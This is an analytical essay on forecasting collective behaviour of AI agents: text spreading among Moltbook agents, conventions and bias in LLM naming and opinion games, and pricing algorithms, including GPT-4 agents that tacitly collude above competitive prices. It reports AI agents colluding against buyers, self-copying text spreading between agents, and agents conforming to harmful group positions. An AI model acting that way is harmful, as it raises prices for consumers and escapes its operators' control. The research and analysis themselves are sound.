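In experiments such as those in *Mind Viruses* (2026), self-copying text has spread among language-model agents. This spread is harder to measure outside the laboratory, because public posts show which agents wrote a phrase but not which had read it.

In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) followed mentions of tools and techniques across Moltbook's communities during its first 12 days. They report an R between 1.26 and 3.53, with mentions doubling every 11.5 to 13 hours. But they calculated R as 1/(1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of agents that had mentioned a given category by the end. As they acknowledge, this formula gives a value above 1 if even one agent mentioned the category. They also based *f* on only the 18,350 agents that had mentioned at least one tool or technique. Including every agent in their data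 lowers the range to 1.09 to 1.39.

The doubling time is also hard to interpret, because Moltbook itself was growing very quickly and mentions would have multiplied even if no agent had copied another. The rate could not have lasted, since doubling every 12 hours turns one agent into 18,350 in about a week. The researchers got better evidence from a test in which they shuffled the times of the mentions. The real timing was unlikely to have arisen by chance for harmless tools and for tools with both harmless and harmful uses, but chance could explain it for risky techniques.

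In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) studied phrases that more than one Moltbook agent used. Their regression implies that an agent's chance of adopting a phrase is about 1% after one exposure and 9% after ten. The 1% happens to match the worked example above, but supports it only weakly, because many of the phrases were probably ordinary expressions that agents would have used anyway. A phrase could be as short as two words, and the average one had more than 800 adoptions in three weeks. The paper also reports a second analysis in which each further exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption, which is hard to reconcile with the first.

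The wiki offers much better data, because its records show what each agent could see when it wrote. De Marzo and colleagues studied how 1,201 agents there chose usernames, which were built from pieces such as "Research" and "Scout". If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it. The researchers reproduced the overall pattern with a simple model in which each newcomer picks three pieces, copying each one from the last thirty names 93% of the time and otherwise inventing it.

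In this model, each newcomer adds three pieces and pushes three old ones out of view, so agents copy a piece 0.93 times on average before it disappears, which makes R 0.93. By the same calculation as before, an invented piece should appear about 14 times in total. The agents used 256 different pieces 4,128 times, an average of 16 times each. But 138 agents used "Scout". The researchers found nothing that set the day's popular pieces apart except that some agent had used them first. With R so close to 1, luck alone produces very unequal results, and studying the pieces would not have helped a forecaster predict which ones would become popular.

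Uneven readership makes the outcome even less predictable. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) counted how many different agents commented on each Moltbook agent's posts. The median was 6, the mean 14.4 and the maximum 1,031. If 1% of those commenters stored a text, the median agent would pass it to an average of 0.06 others and the most popular agent to about ten. How far a text spreads may therefore depend on whether a popular agent picks it up early. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found that in a simulated network, 43% of carriers passed a self-spreading text to nobody, while the top 20% accounted for 62% of the spread. *Turbulent Epidemics* (2026) shows that when individuals differ enough in how easily they catch and transmit a disease, even defining a basic R is difficult.

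On a finite forum, such hubs lower the threshold but don't remove it. De Marzo and colleagues argue in their Moltbook study that hubs do remove it, so misinformation could persist indefinitely, but the mathematical result they rely on applies to idealised networks of unlimited size. Most Moltbook posts also stopped receiving comments within a few hours, which limits how long a text stays in view unless agents store it elsewhere.

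### Where the analogy fails

The formula for R assumes that every contact carries the same chance of copying. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this with simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Each agent saw a political post and how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, then decided whether to share it too. When 2 of the 10 accounts an agent followed had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

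If agents share a text only after several of their contacts have, it can die out when one agent starts it and still spread widely when many do. In networks with hubs, the posts reached at least half the agents only if enough agents shared them at the start, and the minimum ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% of agents. An observer who had only seen posts started by a single agent would have concluded that these posts couldn't spread. The researchers could predict the outcomes, including the tipping points, after measuring how agents responded to different numbers of contacts and of contacts who had shared the post. But these agents all ran on one small model and had no memory of earlier decisions. On a forum whose agents have different owners, models and histories, nobody can measure every agent this way.

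Removing a text may also be harder than the model suggests. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found that once simulated agents agreed on a claim, the consensus was far harder to remove than it had been to establish. Restoring the conditions from before an outbreak might therefore not end it. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) simulated alarm spreading through a crowd of agents and found that neither of two standard epidemic models could fit both the rise and the later phase with a single set of parameters.

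Texts also mutate faster than most diseases, because agents rewrite what they read. On the wiki, agents that saw only "#4" as the label for a fourth question still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and those that saw only "confirmed" wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. A longer text can change in many more places. Most changes will make no difference, but a version that agents copy more readily will spread at the expense of the others, so an R measured on the original can be too low. A researcher who searches for exact phrases will also lose track of the text as it changes.

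Developers can alter many agents at once, which no health authority can do with people. If an update to a widely used model halves the chance of copying, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6 as soon as the agents switch to it. An update that makes agents follow written advice more closely could raise R. Agents can also receive a text without passing it to each other, as Moltbook's agents did when they all downloaded the same instruction file. In that case, a forecaster cannot use R to predict how many agents the text will reach. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats R as a quantity to estimate separately for each deployment, because capacity limits, repeated contacts and rules on what agents may do can all shift the threshold.

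Operators can also stop an outbreak, and its final size then depends heavily on when they act. Drake modelled outbreaks in which R starts at 2 and an intervention later cuts it to 0.5. As the delay before the intervention increased, the average outbreak size grew roughly exponentially and the sizes became harder to predict. OpenAI apparently intervened on the wiki, so forecasting how far the agents' conventions would spread there would have required an estimate of when OpenAI would act, which the growth curve could not provide.

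## Shared conventions among language models: effects that depend on group size

The wiki's records show only one history, so nobody can tell whether "Scout" would have become popular again if the same agents had started over. In a laboratory, researchers can repeat the same experiment dozens of times and change only the number of agents. Two research teams have done this with choices that have no right answer. In one experiment, groups settled on the same choice more reliably as they grew, while in the other, groups above a certain size stopped reaching full agreement.

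### A naming game without a leader

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), language models play a naming game. A program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt includes its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt describes a game with a single partner and doesn't mention a wider group, so no agent is asked to seek agreement beyond the current pair.

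The main experiment used groups of 24 agents and a list of ten letters. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three versions of Meta's Llama. At first, agents rarely matched each other's letters. Then one letter became more common, and soon every agent used it. This took at most 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2. Each agent had a turn or two per round on average. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also agreed, in about as many rounds as smaller groups.

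Some letters became the convention far more often than chance would predict, even though no letter is better than another. The researchers studied this using only two letters, Q and M. The table also shows how many agents that always used one letter were needed to overturn an established convention of using the other.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
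|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Flint Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias, meaning a preference that appears in what groups settle on but not in their members' first choices. The evidence is very strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude. Claude's split was 26 to 14, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

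### Where the bias comes from

The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by giving it different histories. An agent that had just matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, and one that had just failed to match nearly always switched to its partner's letter. These habits were the same for both letters, and the overall share choosing M in the second interaction was still close to half.

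The model began to treat the two letters differently in the third interaction. An agent that had played Q and then M, and failed both times, chose M next 55% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose Q next only 15% of the time, though it would have been 55% if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the share choosing M rose to 56%. Agents then matched on M more often, and each match led them to choose it again.

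A forecaster would have learned nothing useful from the first two interactions alone. The share choosing M fell from 50.8% to 48.7%, which suggested a near tie with a slight trend towards Q. Neither figure was distinguishable from chance, and all 40 groups settled on M.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers tested how firmly a convention holds by starting groups in full agreement on one letter and including some agents that always used the other. With enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched, and with fewer, the group stayed mixed. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups that started on Q moved to M without any committed agents.

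A similar earlier experiment with people found a tipping point of about 25%. The models' figures are too rough for a close comparison. The researchers gave most groups 30 rounds to switch, used a larger group and a shorter memory for Llama 3, and ran each condition only three or ten times.

The Llama 3 result still makes it hard to forecast from a group's current state, because watching an undisturbed group for longer would not have revealed how easily its convention could be overturned. Left undisturbed, a group that agreed on Q was as stable as one that agreed on M. But one committed agent among 48 could overturn Q, while overturning M took six.

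### Larger groups become more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of agents in the same game. Because running thousands of agents directly would have been too expensive, the researchers listed all 1,365 memories an agent could have and recorded how likely the model was to choose each of two words after each one. They then simulated agents that chose words according to these probabilities. Smaller groups of real models behaved much like the simulated groups.

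The team tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 11 pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive. In groups of 24, interaction sometimes created a preference where single agents had none, and sometimes amplified or reversed one they already had. Single Llama agents, for example, favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Given "her" and "his", single agents behaved almost identically across all four models, but groups of Phi-4 and QwQ agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

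As groups grew, they settled on one particular word more often, until they did so every time. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% over four increasing sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

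A simpler calculation shows why the size can vary so much. Suppose each agent independently picks a word with a 52% chance, and the majority wins. The favoured word wins about 55% of the time in a group of 11, 66% in a group of 101, 90% in a group of 1,001 and practically always in a group of 10,001. If the chance is 60%, a group of 101 already gives 98%. Luck largely cancels out in a large group, while the small preference remains. Halving the margin over 50% requires a group about four times as large for the same certainty. In the naming game, the preference develops during play, so the first choices don't reveal it, but larger groups reduce the effect of luck in much the same way.

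NERDS (2026), the research group of one of the study's authors, says the effects of group size "cannot be extrapolated", which is true when going from small groups to large ones. The researchers could still predict the behaviour of large groups from a single model, because they had measured its response to every possible memory. They also derived equations for an infinitely large group, which agreed with the simulations above a certain size. A test of one agent can therefore be very informative if it covers the situations that the other agents will create.

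Large groups of Llama agents often failed to settle on one word when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

### The pull of the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) give agents neither memory nor rewards. Half of a group starts with one opinion and half with the other. A program then picks an agent at random, shows it a list of everyone else's opinions and asks it to pick one to support. The opinions are the letters *k* and *z*, which the program swaps at random to cancel any preference for a letter. A run ends after an average of ten choices per agent.

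Researchers tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached consensus in each of 20 runs, while groups of the same size running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One formula describes nearly all the models. Let *m* be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. It is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone supports the first. The chance that an agent chooses the first opinion is approximately

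P(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)].

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. Its steepness is set by β, which the researchers call the majority force. At β = 0 every agent picks either option with equal probability, and at a high β nearly every agent joins the majority.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents support the first opinion, so *m* = 0.2. If β is 0.9, the next agent chooses that opinion with a probability of 58.9%. This is slightly less than its current share, so the majority tends to shrink. If β is 1.2, the probability is 61.8% and the majority tends to grow. The group is in balance when the chance of choosing an opinion equals its current share, which gives

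*m* = tanh(β*m*).

When β is 1 or less, the only solution is *m* = 0, so no lasting majority forms. At β = 0.9, any early lead fades. At β = 1.2, there are also solutions at about 0.66 and −0.66, where about 83% of the agents hold one opinion and 17% the other. Either opinion can become the majority. Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each small magnetic moment tends to line up with the others.

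The value β = 1 is therefore a threshold. Raising β from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the group evenly split in the long run, but raising it from 0.9 to 1.2 produces a large and lasting majority.

### The critical group size

Full agreement requires a much stronger pull. Even if everyone else holds the same opinion, an agent still chooses the other one with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents then has about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which is less than one only if

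β > ½ ln *N*.

De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating the size of random fluctuations. The threshold is about 1.15 for 10 agents, 2.3 for 100 and 3.45 for 1,000, while the measured β of most models falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the size at which β equals the threshold. The time needed to agree grows slowly with the number of agents below that size and exponentially above it, so full agreement becomes practically unreachable in larger groups.

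The critical size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. For GPT-4o, the time to agree would have risen gently across groups of 10, 20 and 40 agents. Extrapolating that trend to 200 agents, above the critical size of 80, would have given a badly wrong forecast.

A group that has just passed the critical size can still be nearly unanimous. For 80 agents, the threshold is a β of about 2.2, at which the equation puts about 99% of agents on the same side. The researchers count a group as cohesive only if it is unanimous. A single dissenter matters when a decision needs every agent's consent. But when the risk is that too many agents will do the same thing at the same time, 99% agreement is hardly better than 100%, and the risk declines only when β gets much closer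 to 1.

More capable models generally had larger critical sizes. Among the models with a measurable limit, the critical size rose roughly exponentially with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and on five other benchmarks. The threshold formula helps explain why a modest change in a model can have a large effect. If β does not change as the group grows, each increase of 1 in β multiplies the size of the largest group that can agree by e², or about 7.4.

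However, this trend rests on only a few models and has a clear exception. The tested version of GPT-4o is about a month newer than that of GPT-4 Turbo, but its critical size is less than a tenth as large. An operator who switched 200 agents from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o could therefore lose full agreement among them after what looked like a routine upgrade. If the next model will be more capable, a forecaster has reason to expect the critical size to change, and some reason to expect it to rise, but needs to measure it again.

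The study, *AI agents can coordinate via majority following beyond human scale*, appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026. AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares the models' limits with the 150 to 200 social relationships that one person can supposedly maintain. That comparison is loose. ScienceAlert's *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* points out that people coordinate through relationships, language, institutions and shared goals, whereas these agents only saw lists of simple choices. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results show a basic ingredient of cooperation, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

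### Why size has opposite effects

Larger groups were more likely to choose a particular word in the naming game but less likely to reach full agreement in the opinion game. These results are compatible because the agents see different things. In the naming game, an agent sees its last five interactions regardless of group size. In the opinion game, it sees everyone's opinion, so its prompt gets longer as the group grows, and most models respond less strongly to a majority in a long list. Rewards and memory also differ between the games, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of each feature.

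In a third experiment, according to Mreža's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, researchers linked to NTT Research and Harvard showed each agent part of a national flag and let the agents discuss which country the flag belonged to. Groups of about 16 agents did best. Smaller groups lacked enough evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members confirmed each other's guesses.

A forecaster who knows only that a network will grow from ten agents to a hundred can't tell whether agreement will become more or less likely. That depends on what each agent sees, remembers and gains by agreeing. Tests with ten agents can also mislead in either direction. Ten GPT-4o agents agree easily in the opinion game, but a hundred exceed their critical size. Ten QwQ agents may settle on either "Black" or "White", and the winner becomes certain only in groups a thousand times larger.

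### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

The choices in both main experiments are artificial, since nothing depends on whether a group settles on Q or M. An agent with a real task might have good reasons to resist the majority. Agents can form conventions when something is at stake, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, but those agents shared an aim. The evidence for norms on Moltbook is weaker.

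Some evidence suggests that conformity also affects choices that matter. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* that agents which behave well individually can reach harmful positions as a group. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that this and another follow-up study suggest agents can adopt wrong answers and unsafe values through conformity.

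The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested five versions of their question on three models. With Llama 3 70B, two versions gave very different results, which the tanh curve doesn't describe well. One version gave a smaller deviation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the researchers called the opinions "yes" and "no" instead of *k* and *z*, the models preferred "yes" so strongly that swapping the labels no longer cancelled the preference. Real options nearly always mean something, so a β measured with meaningless letters may be a poor guide to how models choose between them. A critical size of 80 is best read as a result for one model and one prompt.

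The differences in β don't seem to come from an inability to count. When the researchers asked for the most frequent letter in a list, GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well as the newer GPT models, even though it hardly followed majorities in the opinion game.

Another possibility is that the models recognise the games. The naming game is well known in research on conventions, and its rules and results probably appear in the models' training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the experiment with two differently worded prompts and with random six-character strings in place of letters, and groups still developed collective biases. A model could hardly have memorised which of two random strings a group should settle on. It could still have learned from its training data to repeat a success and copy a partner after a failure, which would explain why groups agree at all. Agents might follow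 these habits less strictly in a task that looks less like a game.

Every group in the two main experiments ran on a single model, but agents on an open forum run on many. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest further research on mixed groups. The majority-following rule already gives a prediction for these groups, because an agent in the opinion game sees only names and opinions. It can't tell which models the others run on, so it should respond to a given list the same way in a mixed group.

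If half the agents have a β of 0.5 and half have a β of 2, the average is 1.25. Because the average is above 1, a lasting majority forms, although the agents with a β of 0.5 could not sustain one on their own. By the same rule, if ten agents in a group of 100 had a β of 1, about one of them would dissent at any time, however strongly the other 90 conformed. Mixing models may therefore prevent unanimity but still allow a large majority.

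The outcome of the naming game is harder to predict for groups that mix different models, because the models can assign higher probability to opposite words, as they do with "her" and "his". A researcher could combine the stored probabilities of several models and simulate the result. But the game covers only agents that gain by matching each other, not agents whose owners compete, such as sellers who can each win customers by charging less than the rest.

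## Pricing algorithms: effects that appear only when competitors adopt too

Sellers who compete for the same customers usually keep each other's prices down. In Germany this pressure seems to have weakened after 2017, when software that learns to set petrol prices became widely available. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised a station's profit margin only if the station had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

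### Finding the stations that had adopted

No public record shows which stations use pricing software. But German stations must report every price change within a minute, so the researchers could look for signs of the software in the prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, summarise the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team measured how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and local weather. For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

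The margin is the pump price minus tax and the wholesale cost. It averaged about 8.3 cents a litre at stations without the software, according to the working paper that Assad, Clark and colleagues released in January 2021. In an ordinary regression, adoption had almost no effect on the margin. That result could be misleading. For instance, if stations adopt the software when local competition gets tougher, the competition could lower their margins and offset any gain from the software.

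The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters may train and subsidise stations that adopt a new technology, for reasons that have little to do with conditions at any one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 15%. The method would fail if headquarters had changed something else about pricing at the same time. But such a change should also have raised margins at stations without local competitors, where the study found no rise on average.

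In the 2021 version, margins in two-station markets did not change when one station adopted a pricing algorithm, but rose by 3.2 cents, or 38%, when both did. The pattern has stayed the same across versions, but the estimated size of the increase has varied. Assad and colleagues put it at 28% in 2020, Clark and Ershov give almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, and Ershov gave 30% in a 2024 talk hosted by MSI.

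The main weakness is that nobody observed a station adopting the software. Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted software from the Danish company a2i Systems, but a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. A station might also look like an adopter because it was reacting to a rival's software. This can't have happened everywhere, since the 2021 version found 390 two-station markets with only one apparent adopter. Random labeling mistakes would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. It is harder to rule out that two managers changed their pricing together without any software. The results held when the researchers dropped the 30 or so markets where both stations seemed to adopt in the same month, but that left only 69 markets in which both had adopted.

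### What the first adopters and the first months would have suggested

Suppose a forecaster in late 2017 wanted to predict petrol prices as more stations adopted pricing software. They would naturally have looked at markets where only one station had adopted it. Margins there had not changed, so they would have concluded that the software was harmless to drivers.

The conclusion fails because markets with two adopters are rare at first and then quickly become common. If stations adopt independently of each other, the share of two-station markets where both have adopted is the square of the share of stations that have adopted. The table combines this squared share with the 38% rise, on the assumption that a single adopter has no effect.

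| Stations that have adopted | Two-station markets where both have | Average rise in margins across all two-station markets |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 4% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 80% | 64% | 24% |

At 20% adoption the average rise is 1.5%, which would be easy to miss among ordinary movements in petrol prices. Scaling it up in proportion to adoption would give a forecast of 6% at 80% adoption, when the correct figure is 24%. In markets with three stations that must all adopt, the share of markets affected is the cube of the adoption rate, so it is even lower at first.

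Looking only at markets where both stations had adopted would not have helped a forecaster in the first few months. According to the 2021 version, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted. Until then, a forecast based on either the current margin or its current slope would have predicted no change.

The length of this delay is less certain than the rise itself. The data end in December 2018, so a market where both stations adopted in mid-2017 has only about six months of data after the rise began. In many markets the second station adopted later, which leaves even less data.

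By 2015 the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke had argued that algorithms could help firms detect price cuts and respond to them. Other researchers later argued that software which predicts demand better can also make a price cut more tempting. A forecaster who knew both arguments would have had good reason to watch the markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, but no good estimate of how much prices would rise there or when.

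### Why retaliation can keep a price high

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns €1,000 a day. If one cuts its price, it earns €1,500 a day and its rival earns €200, until the rival responds. If both charge the low price, each earns €600. On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does.

Suppose that each station responds to a price cut with two days of low prices and then returns to the high price. Over those two days, the station that made the cut earns €400 a day less than if it had left its price alone, or €800 less in total. The cut is profitable only if it goes unanswered long enough for the station to gain more than that.

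If the rival takes three days to respond, the cut earns an extra €1,500 before the response and loses €800 after it, for a net gain of €700. If the rival responds within an hour, the cut earns only about €21 before the same €800 loss, for a net loss of nearly €780. Two stations that respond slowly therefore have a reason to keep undercutting each other, but that reason disappears if both respond quickly.

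The example also shows why one adopter may not be enough to keep prices high. A station with fast software deters its slow rival from cutting, but the slow rival can't deter the fast station, which still gains €700 from each cut. The high price is stable only when both respond quickly. Economists call this tacit collusion because, unlike the members of a cartel, the stations don't need to communicate or agree on a price.

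The example allows only two prices, so it leaves out one way a single fast station could raise prices by itself. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms Consumer Harm and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that a slow seller may give up competing on price because it expects a faster one to undercut it. The slow seller then charges more, and the fast seller charges slightly less than that but still more than under normal competition. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* finds a matching pattern in online shops, where firms that could change prices only weekly charged about 30% more for the same products than the firm with the fastest technology. *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition* (Harrington, 2020) also concludes from a theoretical model that a single adopter can weaken competition, although several weaken it more.

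The finding that average margins rise only when both stations adopt comes from data on German petrol, where customers can compare prices on their phones, so it may not hold in every market. The 2021 version also raises the possibility that a lone adopter's margin rises while its rival's falls, which would leave the average unchanged.

Retailers can retaliate without learning software. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes sellers in Melbourne that coordinated through a platform for sharing price data. When a smaller rival took too long to follow a price rise, the largest retailer let prices collapse, and in one case it sold below wholesale cost for four weeks.

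### How programs learn to retaliate

In the worked example, the stations already know how to respond to a price cut. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can learn such responses by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, in which each program estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices it has recently seen. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and corrects the estimate after seeing the profit.

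The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, although nobody told them to cooperate and they could not send messages. When one program cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Trial and error can produce this pattern because a program earns little if it keeps its price high while its rival charges less, so it learns to follow a cut. Once it does so reliably, its rival learns that cutting its own price does not increase its profit.

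This learning takes a long time, which fits the delay in Germany. After both stations there had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to answer a price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Speed of response was one of the signs used to identify adopters, so faster reactions alone would prove little. The difference between cuts and rises is better evidence because the method of identifying adopters would not produce it automatically.

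Critics doubt that the simulations describe real pricing software. Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit a program that uses it. Assad and colleagues also cite a 1990 proof by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that sellers can't reach collusive prices if they learn only from past responses and then choose the best price for the moment. The only detailed public description of a petrol-pricing algorithm, from a2i, seems closer to this passive kind of learning. Assad and colleagues reply that even such software could support high prices if it plans a sequence of prices rather than just the next one.

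Programs might also raise prices by making the same mistake. If two of them test higher prices at the same time, neither loses many customers to the other, and each may underestimate how much its customers care about price. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) shows in a model that consumers do worse when firms' pricing algorithms are more strongly correlated, even if the firms never communicate. A forecaster who sees prices rise after joint adoption can't tell from the prices alone whether retaliation or correlated behaviour caused the rise. The cause matters because giving the firms different software would reduce the correlation but might leave the retaliation in place.

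### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need long training in a particular market, which removes one of the main objections to the simulations. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two competing firms a GPT-4 agent and let the agents set prices for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention cooperation, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also a program.

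The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, by a margin that depended on a few lines of their instructions. One version repeated that the agent should not do anything that undermines profit. The other encouraged risky experiments and stated that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Each version had 21 runs. Prices were clearly higher with the first version, and the two firms' total profit came close to what a monopolist owning both would earn.

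Agents given the first version also answered, when asked, that undercutting a competitor sells more, so the second version did not simply supply a missing fact. A manager who wrote either version would probably see nothing in it about competitors' prices that a lawyer should check.

Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' notes. Agents with the first version wrote more often about avoiding price wars, but such remarks were rare in both, at 221 of 88,419 sentences in total. In a stronger test, they rewound the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and continued. Prices were substantially higher than without the replacement. This shows that an agent's plan to avoid a price war raises prices, but not how much of the original effect such plans explain.

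The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. This doesn't strongly support either the hope that better models will do what regulators presumably want or the fear that they will collude more effectively.

Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues tested which models could find the best price for a firm with no competitor, and GPT-4 did best. Such a test can show whether an agent does its job, but not how two of these agents will affect each other's customers.

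### More sellers, mixed software and new agents

Experiments suggest that collusion between language models breaks down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), three agents told to value future profits raised prices by 36%, while four raised them by 11% and five by 3%. Agents that cared mainly about immediate profit priced competitively, as the worked example would suggest, because later punishment doesn't deter a seller that ignores the future.

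In the same study, language models competed against Q-learning programs for 1,000 periods without ever settling into collusion, and prices stayed near the competitive level. Fish and colleagues, however, report that their results held when the two firms used different pricing agents. Collusion may therefore require competitors to adopt software that responds in compatible ways, and nobody yet has a general rule for which programs are compatible. Xu, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that the order in which firms adopt also matters, including whether a rival moves from fixed rules to learning.

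*Sticky Collusion* (2026) examined what happens when a firm replaces its agent. In a small pilot with the model GPT-6-Luna, the researchers copied the market of Fish and colleagues, where the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93. Three of five markets became collusive within 30 periods. The researchers then ran several versions of each of these three markets for another ten periods, which gave 30 added periods per version. With the original agents, both firms priced in the collusive range in all 30 added periods. With one fresh agent they did so in 9, and with two fresh agents in 1.

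The replacement ended the collusion by making prices even higher, because the fresh agents opened near the highest price they were allowed to charge. Ten periods are too few to show where prices would have settled. An observer who measured only whether the collusion had ended would have forecast lower prices and been wrong, at least in the short run.

The two markets in the pilot where no collusion formed also stayed above the monopoly price. Sellers gain nothing from charging so much, since even a monopolist would charge less. Some of Fish and colleagues' agents also priced above the monopoly level. At least part of the high pricing in these experiments may therefore be due to poor judgement, not successful retaliation. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports similar evidence. In auctions where both buyers and sellers make offers, prices approached the competitive level less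 well with language models than with people.

Agents can also restrict competition without matching prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language-model firms with persistent memory divided several products among themselves, each concentrating on some, although they could not communicate directly. It also describes a study in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of language-model shopping agents, which harmed buyers without any agreement to do so. That harm depended on adoption on both sides of the market, so counting only the sellers with pricing software would have missed part of the cause.

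### Where to expect the effect

How far these results extend beyond petrol is disputed. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that algorithms amplify a market's existing tendencies. In its view, they may help sellers coordinate in markets with few sellers and nearly identical products, but those markets were already prone to coordination. Where products differ and new sellers can enter easily, ICLE expects faster pricing to strengthen competition. The steep decline that *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports when the number of sellers rises from three to five fits this view. But the effect in petrol still matters even if algorithms only amplified an existing tendency, because margins rose by around a third.

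Fish and colleagues note that firms including Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. To predict the effect on prices, a forecaster needs to know in how many markets all the main competitors have adopted it, and for how long. The total number of firms using it would be a poor guide. Clark and Ershov call for a census of petrol-pricing software, which would also show whether rivals use the same program.

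Public authorities have lagged behind the use of pricing software. In 2018, around the time margins began to rise, Germany's Monopolies Commission concluded that it needed more evidence before recommending changes to the law. The first version of the petrol study appeared two years later. In most countries, a firm that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise.

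Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and look for programs that punish price cuts. A test of a language model would have to use the firm's actual instructions and include the agents the model is likely to meet, because both can change the result. It would also have to run long enough for the agents to learn. Petrol margins took about a year to rise, but automated traders that react to the same signal can move a market within minutes.

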